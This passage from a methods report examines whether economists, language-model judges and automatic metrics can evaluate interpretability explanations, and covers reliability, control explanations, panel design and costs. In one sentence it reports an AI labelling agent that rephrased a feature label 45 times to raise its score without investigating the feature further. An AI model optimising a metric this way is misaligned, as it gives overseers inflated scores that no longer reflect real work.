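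Combining metrics did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average would have. In one of the better cases, the best combination explained a third of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. But with only 25 of those explanations and 127 combinations to choose from, some of that fit is due to luck.

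### How noise limits a correlation

A low correlation between ratings and a metric does not always mean that they measure different things, because noise in either one pulls the correlation towards zero. This is called *attenuation*. If $R_M$ is the reliability of the metric and $R_E$ that of the economists' ratings, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_M\,R_E}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that perfectly reliable scores would have.

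Suppose a metric has a reliability of 0.9 and a single economist's rating has a reliability of 0.28, like that of the referees at the finance conference. Even if both measure the same quality, the expected correlation between them is √(0.9 × 0.28) = 0.50. The average rating of eleven economists has a reliability of 0.81 by the Spearman–Brown formula, which raises the expected correlation to √(0.9 × 0.81) = 0.85.

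The same observed correlation can therefore reflect different underlying correlations, depending on how many economists a bank uses. An observed correlation of 0.30 corresponds to an underlying correlation of 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 with one economist and 0.35 with the average of eleven.

The metric can also be noisier than the economists' judgements. Van der Ben and colleagues found a reliability of only 0.18 for detection scores in one model. At that level, even the average judgement of eleven economists could be expected to correlate with the scores at only 0.38. A bank that found such a low correlation might blame its economists, when the cause was that it had scored each label on too few texts.

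Noise does not explain the weak results for counterfactual explanations. Individual raters agreed little, but about 24 of them rated each explanation. Even if the average ratings had a reliability of just 0.5 and the metrics were perfectly repeatable, correcting for attenuation would only raise the trust score's correlation from 0.31 to 0.43, and a correlation of 0.1 to 0.14. Six of the seven metrics would still barely correlate with people's ratings.

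The formula gives an expected correlation, and small studies can produce values well above or below it. With 30 explanations and an expected correlation of 0.50, results between about 0.2 and 0.7 would not be surprising. The formula also assumes that errors in the ratings are unrelated to errors in the metric. If economists and a language model both overrate long explanations, this shared bias can raise the correlation between their scores above the formula's ceiling.

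### When experts' labels score badly

Experts can also write explanations, and a metric can then score them. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of labels for 27 SAE features. Interpretability researchers wrote one set after testing prompts and strengthening the features to see what happened. An AI agent with similar tools wrote the second. EleutherAI's standard software wrote the third by summarising example texts. A language model then scored all of them (in %):

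| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| AI agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Standard software | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The headline figures, 58% for the researchers and 82% and 84% for the machines, exaggerate the gap because they compare the researchers' detection score with the machines' averages. When the three metrics are averaged for both, the researchers were 14 to 16 points behind. They still had the best label for only one of the 27 features.

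Either the researchers wrote worse labels or the scorer could not use good ones, and some examples suggest the scorer was the problem. For one feature, the software's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The researchers' label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A text that contains "so far" fits both labels, and few random texts contain "thus far" or "to date", so a careful reader should have done about equally well with either label. The scorer, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, probably misapplied the longer one.

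Another of the researchers' labels described the feature as predicting that the next word will concern applications. It scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for a label that described the preceding text. A detection test measures how well a label identifies the texts that activate a feature, so a label about the feature's effect is at a disadvantage even if it is right. The embedding scores were nearly equal, which also suggests that the researchers had usually found the right subject.

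The labels may still be partly at fault. The researchers tried to cover weak activations, which are messier than strong ones, so their labels became long and full of conditions. A label that a language model cannot apply might confuse an economist too. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the researchers' labels better, but they judged them by their own criteria, which the labels were written to meet. They could settle the question by asking people to use each set of labels to predict where the features are active.

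Their project also shows what an audit can find. Before the comparison, they checked the software's labels for 50 features by hand and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, three were unclear or too long, and only two were factually wrong. Detection could have exposed some of the labels that were too broad or too narrow, but it gives good scores to descriptions of the input even when the output matters more. In such cases it is useful that experts disagree with the metric, because if they always agreed with it, an audit would find nothing the metric had missed.

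### Whether the task or the expertise matters

The table compares the studies so far in which people and machines assessed the same explanations or features. It also includes the experiment in which doctors predicted activity.

| Study | People | What they did | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | The researchers themselves | Found the intruder | Claude on the same task | 0.85 |
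| Paulo and Belrose | The researchers themselves | Found the intruder | Embedding score | 0.48 |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | Five medical experts | Predicted activity from a label | Real activity | 0.81 |
| Liu and colleagues | Two SAE researchers | Rated plausibility | A language model's rating | 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Liedeker and colleagues | 167 lay people | Rated five qualities | Seven formulas | 0.31 at most |

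Correlations were high in studies where people did the same task as the machine or had to predict something observable. But these people were also experts, while the raters in the study with the lowest correlations were not. Comparing the studies therefore cannot show which difference matters, the task or the expertise.

The two rows for Paulo and Belrose are more informative because they share the same people, features and human scores. The correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the machine measured how similar the extracts were instead of doing the intruder task. Part of the drop is due to ability, since the embedding model is tiny, but the weakest language model that did the intruder task still reached 0.64. The task also mattered when lawyers judged legal documents, as the same lawyers were far better at comparing documents than at scoring them.

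Giving people and machines the same question does not always make their judgements interchangeable. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked 216 lay people and 14 language models to rate explanations of film recommendations on the same six scales. The people barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04 to 0.11), and the model closest to them ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order (Kendall's tau of 0.41). The questions were about satisfaction and persuasion, so they had no right or wrong answers.

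The task therefore seems to matter a great deal, especially whether it has a correct answer. The effect of expertise is unknown, because none of these studies gave the same task to experts and lay people and compared both with a metric. Expertise could matter a lot for some economic labels. For example, an economist will recognise that a feature for monetary tightening should respond to texts about a central bank selling bonds, while someone who does not know that these sales can tighten policy will miss those texts.

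### Whether a metric can replace the experts

The reverse claim is that a bank can use a metric instead of asking economists. The metric would have to reproduce what economists would say, and when formulas for counterfactual explanations were tested against lay people's judgements, they failed to reproduce them. A language model acting as a rater has a better chance of matching economists' judgements.

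Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a language model is good enough to replace human raters. At least three people must rate the same explanations, usually 50 to 100. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's ratings or that person's are closer to the ratings of the remaining people.

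Suppose three economists rate an explanation 4, 4 and 2, and the model rates it 4. When the test leaves out the third economist, the model matches the other two exactly and the third economist is two points away, so the model wins. When the test leaves out the first economist, the remaining ratings are 4 and 2. The model and the first economist tie because both gave a 4, and a tie counts as a win for both.

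Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of explanations on which the model does at least as well as economist $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which economist $j$ does at least as well as the model. The model beats economist $j$ if the data show with statistical significance that

$$\rho_j^f>\rho_j^h-\varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for online workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for running several tests. With three economists, it must beat at least two.

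For example, if $\rho_j^f$ is 0.70 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.65 over 100 explanations, the model beats that economist with the 0.2 allowance. Without it, the 0.05 difference would be far from significant.

In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets, but the result often depended on the prompt. On one dataset, where three experts had rated summaries, every model failed until the prompt included four examples of human ratings. A bank that ran the test would therefore learn only about the model and prompt it used, and would have to repeat the test after changing either.

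The test measures whether a judge agrees with the economists, not whether their answers are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge always gives the majority's answer or the average rating. If most economists prefer the attribution that swaps energy prices and wages, a model must choose it too to score well.

The film recommendations show that people and models can make the same mistake. Participants saw five types of explanation, only one of which used the path the system had actually followed to its recommendation. People and language models both ranked that type last. People gave the highest rank to explanations written by a language model that had no information about what the user had watched or how the system worked, so it could only invent the reasons. The truthful explanations were much shorter, at about 28 words on average, which probably contributed to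 their low rank, since both people and models rated longer explanations higher. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither group reliably detects false content. A bank could replace these raters with a language model and lose very little, because their ratings were not a guide to which explanations were true.

Replacing experts with a score can also change how explanations are written. Parkhamchuk and Payne let their agent see its scores, and it rephrased one feature's label 45 times to gain two percentage points without investigating the feature further. Its labels became more like those of the standard software because the scorer gave that style higher scores.

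### What the test would need with economists

Calderon and colleagues' test is hard to pass when the human raters disagree, because chance then largely determines who comes closer to the rest. This could be a serious obstacle with economists. Spreading the work over many busy people also weakens the test, because each person rates fewer items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated just ten pairs of texts each, which left the test for each person far too weak to be informative.

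A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), solves the second problem by not requiring the same people to rate everything. It repeatedly draws a random sample of explanations with at least three human ratings each, replaces one of the ratings with the model's, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, the model passes if it is clear that disagreement (one minus Krippendorff's alpha) grows by less than 10%. About 100 explanations are often enough, so 30 economists could supply the data by rating ten each. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, and in 95 when each used its best prompt.

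Omar and colleagues recommend their test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the ratings have too little in common for a model to reproduce. The panel that rated explanations of control systems met this condition for clarity, but not for trust or accuracy. If economists agree as little about accuracy, a bank cannot use this kind of test to find out whether a model could replace them.

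Both tests check whether a machine can replace a person. To test whether an economist can replace a metric, a researcher would have to reverse the roles. Three or more language models would form the panel, each doing the detection task on the same labels and texts, and the economist would be the candidate. The allowance would have to change sign, because an economist costs more than a metric and should have to do clearly better to be worth it. The economist would also have to answer in the same form as the models, since a rating of 4 out of 5 has no natural equivalent among detection scores.

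Reversing the alternative annotator test would reward economists for agreeing with language models, even when the models are wrong. A detection task doesn't need the reversed test, because the researcher knows which texts activated the feature and can count how many answers the economists and the models each got right. The alternative annotator test is useful when no correct answer is available, as is usually the case when economists judge whether an explanation is convincing. But then the metric measures something other than what the economists are judging.

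### The missing comparison with economists

No published study appears to have compared economists' judgements of explanations with an automatic interpretability metric's scores for the same explanations. The nearest work in economics reviews interpretability methods but does not make this comparison. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) takes its main example of why interpretability matters from medicine. Algorithms that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used it to decide who could go home would endanger patients with asthma.

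If a model's reasoning is unsound, doctors would rightly object to a correct explanation of it, although a perturbation test would confirm the explanation. Researchers running a study with economists would therefore need more than one correlation, and would have to ask the economists separately whether an explanation describes the model and whether the model's reasoning is sound.

Until someone runs such a study, results from other fields have to serve as a guide. It is reasonable to expect that economists could predict a feature's activity from a good economic label, as the doctors did with medical ones, but there is much less reason to expect their ratings to reproduce a metric's scores. To run the study, a researcher could already compute detection scores for the 7,278 economic features in *Financial Brain Scan*, and would then need only the economists' answers.

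## How to design a panel of economists

To find out whether its economists can judge explanations, a central bank has to test them on explanations it already knows to be right or wrong. Suppose it collects 30 attributions from the inflation model and 30 labels for SAE features in a language model that reads central bank minutes. Half of each kind are genuine, and the other half are *control explanations*, which researchers have deliberately made wrong. Eleven economists judge all 60, because if they agree as weakly as referees do, it takes eleven raters to reach a reliability of 0.8.

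### Choosing the question

The bank should first write down which property it wants to measure. If the only question on the form is "How good is this explanation?", each economist has to decide which property to rate. The bank can measure faithfulness by asking whether the explanation describes how the model reached its forecast, and expert alignment by asking whether an economist would explain the forecast this way. To measure usefulness, it needs to give the economists a task to do with the explanation, such as finding a faulty input.

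Here the bank wants to assess faithfulness, which it would otherwise measure with a metric. It should still ask the economists to rate expert alignment and the soundness of the model's reasoning, each on its own scale, so that those who object to the model are less likely to mark a true explanation as false.

The researchers also have to make sure the genuine explanations are true. They can check an attribution by changing the inputs and running the model again. A language model wrote the SAE labels, so some will be wrong. Before counting a label as genuine, the researchers should test it on several hundred texts, including passages from the same minutes that almost fit the label but don't.

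### Control explanations

The simplest control pairs a forecast or feature with a true explanation of a different one. The panel sees one month's forecast with another month's attribution, or a feature with another feature's label. The two forecasts should differ from the average by the same amount. Otherwise the contributions will not add up, and an economist could spot the control by simple arithmetic. An economist who accepts many of these controls is approving any explanation that sounds economic.

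A model that has learned nothing provides another kind of control. The inflation model is a collection of decision trees and has no untrained state, so researchers can instead shuffle the inflation figures among the months and fit the trees to the result. For the language model, they can randomise the parameters, as Heap and colleagues did, and label the features as usual. Such a label may be true of the random network, so the panel has to see it next to a feature of the trained model.

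The most important controls are explanations that are sensible but false. One is the attribution that swaps energy prices and wages. An economist outside the panel can write others from the data and the forecast alone. These controls should be as long as the genuine explanations, because raters tend to prefer longer texts. The researchers must confirm that each control is false, since a good guess may be right. The swapped attribution scores 1.47 points on the perturbation test, barely above the chance level of 1.42, while the correct one scores 1.7. Twenty of the 30 controls should be sensible but false, because these resemble the errors a bank is most likely to miss.

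In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested explanations on professionals and included controls. Three fraud analysts decided whether to approve real online purchases, with 500 purchases in each condition. In some conditions, they saw a model's risk score and the six inputs that an explanation method ranked as most important. In one control, the software picked the inputs at random. In another, it showed irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

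| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Data, score and random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
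| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for models made of decision trees, like the inflation model. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that analysts' accuracy was 76.6% with the raw data and 81.9% with TreeSHAP, but analysts did just as well with the score alone, or with an explanation made of random inputs. The researchers found no evidence that any of the explanation methods helped. If they had compared TreeSHAP only with the raw data, they might have credited the explanations for the increase.

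The choice of measure also mattered. Analysts using LIME, another attribution method, made the most correct decisions but lost the most revenue, because the revenue measure gives more weight to expensive mistakes. Three analysts are too few to rule out a small benefit. They also worked through the conditions in stages, starting with the raw data, so practice may explain some of the time they saved later.

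An earlier study with the same analysts reported that explanations improved accuracy, but half the purchases in it were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the new study, which matched the real rate. A panel on which half the explanations are false has the same problem if false explanations are rarer in daily use. If the economists reject 70% of false explanations and 20% of genuine ones, the probability that an explanation rejected by the panel is false is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 78%. If only a tenth of the explanations in daily use are false, that probability falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.18) = 28%, and most rejections will be false alarms. The bank can keep the even split, which gives the most information for the money, but it has to recalculate this probability for the rate in daily use before using the panel in practice.

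### What each economist sees and does

For each forecast, the economists see the data vintage that the model used, since later revisions could mislead them. The bank does not tell them what inflation turned out to be. To limit hindsight bias, it should include as many forecasts as possible whose outcomes are still unknown, and remove the dates from the others. It should also hide who or what produced each explanation, since a respected name can raise economists' agreement with a statement.

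The economists also need some evidence about the model, because nothing in the swapped attribution itself shows that it is false. A panel that saw only the explanation would be bound to fail, and the bank would learn little about economists from that. The bank can show the panel the model's forecasts for a few other months next to the inputs. If the forecast hardly moved in a month of large wage settlements, an attentive economist has a reason to doubt that wages contributed 1.2 points.

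Before rating an explanation, each economist predicts how the model would behave. For an attribution, the question might be whether the forecast would fall further if energy prices were normal or if wages were normal. The economist answers once before reading the explanation and again afterwards. The first answer shows how much economists can predict from general knowledge. If they are shown a swapped attribution and believe it, their second answers will be worse than their first.

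For an SAE label, each economist reads six extracts and predicts which ones activate the feature, which takes two minutes at 20 seconds per extract. Six extracts are too few to test a label, but if each of the eleven economists gets a different six, the panel covers 66. They all rate the same label, so the researchers can still measure agreement from the ratings.

Economists probably rate an explanation more carefully after trying to use it. If the ratings are good, the bank should keep the prediction task when it uses the panel in practice, because a quick rating by someone who has only read the explanation may be much worse.

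The economists receive no feedback until the end, because feedback could help them learn the model's habits from its explanations and find the later ones more natural. Each economist sees the explanations in a different random order, and six explanations appear twice to test whether the economist gives the same answer both times. Every economist judges every explanation, because otherwise a low average could result from either a bad explanation or a strict group of raters.

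Before the first session, the researchers write down how they will combine the ratings and handle missing answers, and which result they will treat as decisive. Three rating scales, two kinds of explanation and three kinds of control give them 18 comparisons to choose from afterwards, and one of them could look impressive by chance.

### Results for and against relying on the panel

The decisive number could be the probability that a genuine explanation receives a higher average rating for faithfulness than a sensible control. Comparing attributions only with attributions and labels only with labels gives 2 × 15 × 10 = 300 pairs:

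$$A=\frac{1}{300}\sum_{(g,c)}\mathbf 1[\bar r_g>\bar r_c]$$

where $\bar r_g$ and $\bar r_c$ are the panel's average ratings of the genuine explanation and the control, and a tie counts as half. A panel that guessed would score 0.5 on average, and between about 0.33 and 0.67 in 95% of studies of this size.

A score of 0.8 or more would be evidence in favour of the panel, although with 60 explanations, a measured 0.8 could mean a true score anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.92. The researchers should also run the automatic metric, the perturbation test, on the same 60 explanations. If the test separates the swapped attributions from the correct ones better than the economists do, the bank has no reason to drop the test, even if the panel scores 0.8 or more.

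The clearest evidence against the panel would be if the economists scored near 0.5 on the sensible controls but easily rejected the others, even if they agreed strongly with one another. This would mean that they can recognise nonsense, which is useful, but cannot tell a true explanation from a false one that makes economic sense. The experiment with doctors and x-rays suggests that this outcome is likely.

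The economists might also be good at predicting the model's behaviour but bad at rating the explanations. In that case, the bank should keep the prediction task and ignore the ratings. A score of about 0.7 would justify using the panel to choose explanations for closer inspection, but not using it to replace the metric.

### The cost

If eleven economists each spend four minutes on each of sixty explanations, the judging takes 44 hours in total. Each economist works for four hours, plus 24 minutes for the six repeated explanations. Preparing and checking the controls may well take longer than that. At an assumed €100 an hour, the 44 hours would cost about €4,400.

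Treating the 7,278 economic features in the *Financial Brain Scan* study the same way would take about 5,300 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, and cost over €500,000. Automatic detection scores for the same features would cost about $43 at the price Paulo and colleagues reported. One economist could rate all the labels in 485 hours, but single ratings are too unreliable for accepting or rejecting individual labels.

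The full panel could feasibly judge a random sample of 100 labels, which would take about 73 hours. If the panel had passed the test above and found 30 of them inadequate, the bank could conclude that roughly 21 to 39% of all the labels are inadequate, but it would not know which ones. To check the metric as well, the bank should draw some labels from those with low scores.

### Criteria from experts, scores from a model

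Experts can also write down what a good explanation should contain, and a language model can then apply their criteria to any number of explanations. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *T-FIX* for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. One task is to predict whether a patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within twelve hours.

An AI research tool first searched the literature for each task and drafted a list of criteria. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 deteriorate faster and die more often. Ten experts then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and refined the wording. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

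To score an explanation, a language model splits it into separate claims and merges those that repeat each other, so that saying the same thing twice earns nothing. It then discards claims that the input does not support or that do not help explain the prediction, and about 77% of claims survive. Next, it collects the claims related to each criterion and decides whether together they match it completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Each claim receives the score of the best-matching criterion it relates to, and the explanation's score is the average over all $n$ claims:

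$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\in K_i} a_k$$

where $K_i$ is the set of criteria related to claim $i$ and $a_k$ is the score for criterion $k$. Discarded and unrelated claims count as 0.

Suppose economists have written criteria about energy costs and wages, and an explanation of an inflation forecast makes four claims. "Energy costs have pushed up prices" scores 1, "wages are rising" scores 0.5 because it is vague, "hotel prices are far above normal" scores 0 because no criterion mentions hotels, and "shoppers are nervous" scores 0 because the model has no such data. The explanation's score is the average, 1.5/4 = 0.375. Leaving out the hotel claim would raise it to 0.5, even if a hotel price mistakenly entered in cents was the main reason for the forecast.

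The attribution that swaps energy and wages would get the same score as the correct one unless a criterion specified how large each contribution should be. T-FIX measures expert alignment, as Havaldar and colleagues intend, and the language model that applies the criteria does not examine the inner workings of the model that made the prediction. The researchers found no consistent relation between the scores and the accuracy of the predictions, although each task had enough examples to detect a moderate correlation of 0.3 about 86% of the time.

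Pairs of annotators validated the system by checking its work on 35 explanations. They judged the final scoring step 92% accurate, but kappa between the annotators was only 0.41, so they often disagreed about where the mistakes were. The annotators were the researchers themselves and doctoral students in machine learning, whom the experts had trained. The experts also reviewed and discussed 10 to 20 examples for each task and largely agreed with the scores, but this review produced no measure of agreement.

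The choice of language model can matter too. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4o gave explanations of gallbladder surgery images average scores between 0.21 and 0.37, while Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled every claim irrelevant and gave them all zero. Havaldar and colleagues still describe the system as robust to this choice, because the rankings were mostly similar elsewhere.

With ten experts for seven tasks, some tasks had very few, and the earlier version acknowledged that only one expert had checked the criteria for each. This would be risky in economics. An economist who stresses the money supply and one who stresses wage bargaining would write different lists, so the bank's choice of economist would determine which explanations scored well. The system makes it easy to keep both lists and score every explanation against each. If the two scores differed widely, the bank would know that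 the explanation depends on a disputed theory, which an average rating from a mixed panel would hide.

The experts may have kept 90% of the draft because it was good, or because busy people accept a fluent list. Missing criteria are also harder to notice than wrong ones. A bank could have its economists write their own short lists of criteria before they see the draft, then count how many of those criteria the draft lacks.

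For SAE features, an older method is more promising. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the parts of an input that matter, such as the organs in a surgical image. They then scored each group of pixels an explanation method picked out by dividing its overlap with the experts' marks by the total area covered by either. Economists could similarly mark which sentences in central bank minutes are about monetary tightening. If they mark ten sentences and the feature responds to eight, with six in common, the score is 6/(10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5.

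The economists would then judge texts, which they understand, while a computer recorded what the model did. If three economists each assigned 1,000 sentences to the 46 topics of the *Financial Brain Scan* study at 30 seconds per sentence, they would need 25 hours in total, and a researcher could reuse their marks to check all 7,278 features. Many of these features are rare and would not respond to any of the sentences, so the method could not assess them. Jin and colleagues caution that expert marks are too expensive to collect on the scale needed to train a model, but a test needs far fewer.

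### Economists checking a model critic

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example of this division of labour in economics. The researchers used language models to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding states a cause, an outcome, the setting and the direction of the effect, for example that a higher subsidy increased the take-up of insurance in a Chinese province. Three other language models scored every candidate finding from 0 to 3 on six criteria, such as whether the direction matched the paper's preferred estimate. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 27% of candidates.

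Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the study, scored 206 candidates on the same criteria. The critics' scores differed from theirs by only 0.23 points on average, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the professors gave nearly everything full marks, averaging 2.88 out of 3. Giving every candidate a 3 would have produced an average difference of just 0.12 points.

The decisions to keep or discard a candidate are more informative. The professors approved 83.5% of the 206 candidates (172), the critics kept 76.2% (157), and the professors approved 86.6% of those the critics kept (136). The critics therefore discarded 49 candidates, of which the professors approved 36, or 73%. The critics also discarded only 13 of the 34 candidates that the professors rejected. Kappa between the critics and the professors is about 0.15.

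Lee and colleagues describe the filter as conservative, and losing some good findings is harmless when building a dataset. But the critics could not have replaced the professors, because the two groups largely disagreed about which candidates were bad. The researchers could have shown this more directly with control items, by reversing the direction of 30 correct findings and counting how many the critics and the professors each caught.

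More than eight months later, the same professors answered ten questions from each of the benchmark's three tasks. When they predicted the direction of an effect from a description of the setting, they were right on 36% of the economics questions and 70% of the finance questions. Commercial language models averaged 56% and 92% on the same questions. When the professors also saw the result of a related study, they scored 70% and the models 69%.

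In the last task, the researchers had falsified the related study's result without telling anyone. The professors were right on 7 of 30 questions (23%), compared with 50% for the models, and they agreed a third of the time on the questions they shared. These results suggest that a false but plausible statement can mislead professors of economics, which is what a sensible control explanation tests. There were too few people and questions to show that language models know more economics. Checking a finding against the paper it came from is much easier, and a panel that can consult some of the model's other forecasts is closer to doing that.

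In *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research*, Dawid, Harting and colleagues (2026) had economists rate longer work. Their system of AI agents takes a topic and produces research questions, a literature review, a model, data, code, estimates and a report. Two language models scored the output of 26 runs for six qualities, including soundness and economic rigour. Three economists then rated 28 of the outputs for the same qualities without seeing the models' scores. The economists' average was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models' was 0.645. The rank correlation between the economists' and the models' scores was 0.46.

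Much of that correlation may come from differences between the stages of research, since everyone preferred the system's research questions to its code. Within a stage, the correlation ranged from 0.04 for reports to 0.64 for data, though each stage had only four outputs. A bank comparing several explanations of the same forecast would face a similarly hard task, because the explanations would lack the obvious differences that exist between stages.

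All three economists co-wrote the study, and Dawid and colleagues call the comparison preliminary for that reason. The economists gave their own system much lower scores than the models did, although one would expect them to favour it. Their involvement could still have raised the correlation between their scores and the models', because they had helped to develop the system and its evaluation and so knew what the criteria were supposed to mean. Outside economists who read the same criteria might agree less with the models.

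The individual ratings show that letting one expert represent a field is risky. Two of the economists gave average scores of 2.3 and 2.4 out of 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.82. The third gave an average of 3.6, and those ratings correlated at only 0.13 and 0.19 with the others'. On the scale from 0 to 1, the third economist's average is 0.65, almost exactly the models' average. The models would have seemed well calibrated if the study had asked only this economist, but far too generous if it had asked only one of the other two.

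Three raters can reveal such a disagreement but are too few to settle it. The third economist may have applied a different standard, or may have been careless, since they gave identical scores to all four outputs in three of the seven stages. Repeating a few outputs and including some deliberately flawed ones would have helped to show which. Eight outside economists who spent 20 minutes on each of the 28 outputs would need about 75 hours in total, a small amount of work compared with building a system with seven teams of AI agents.
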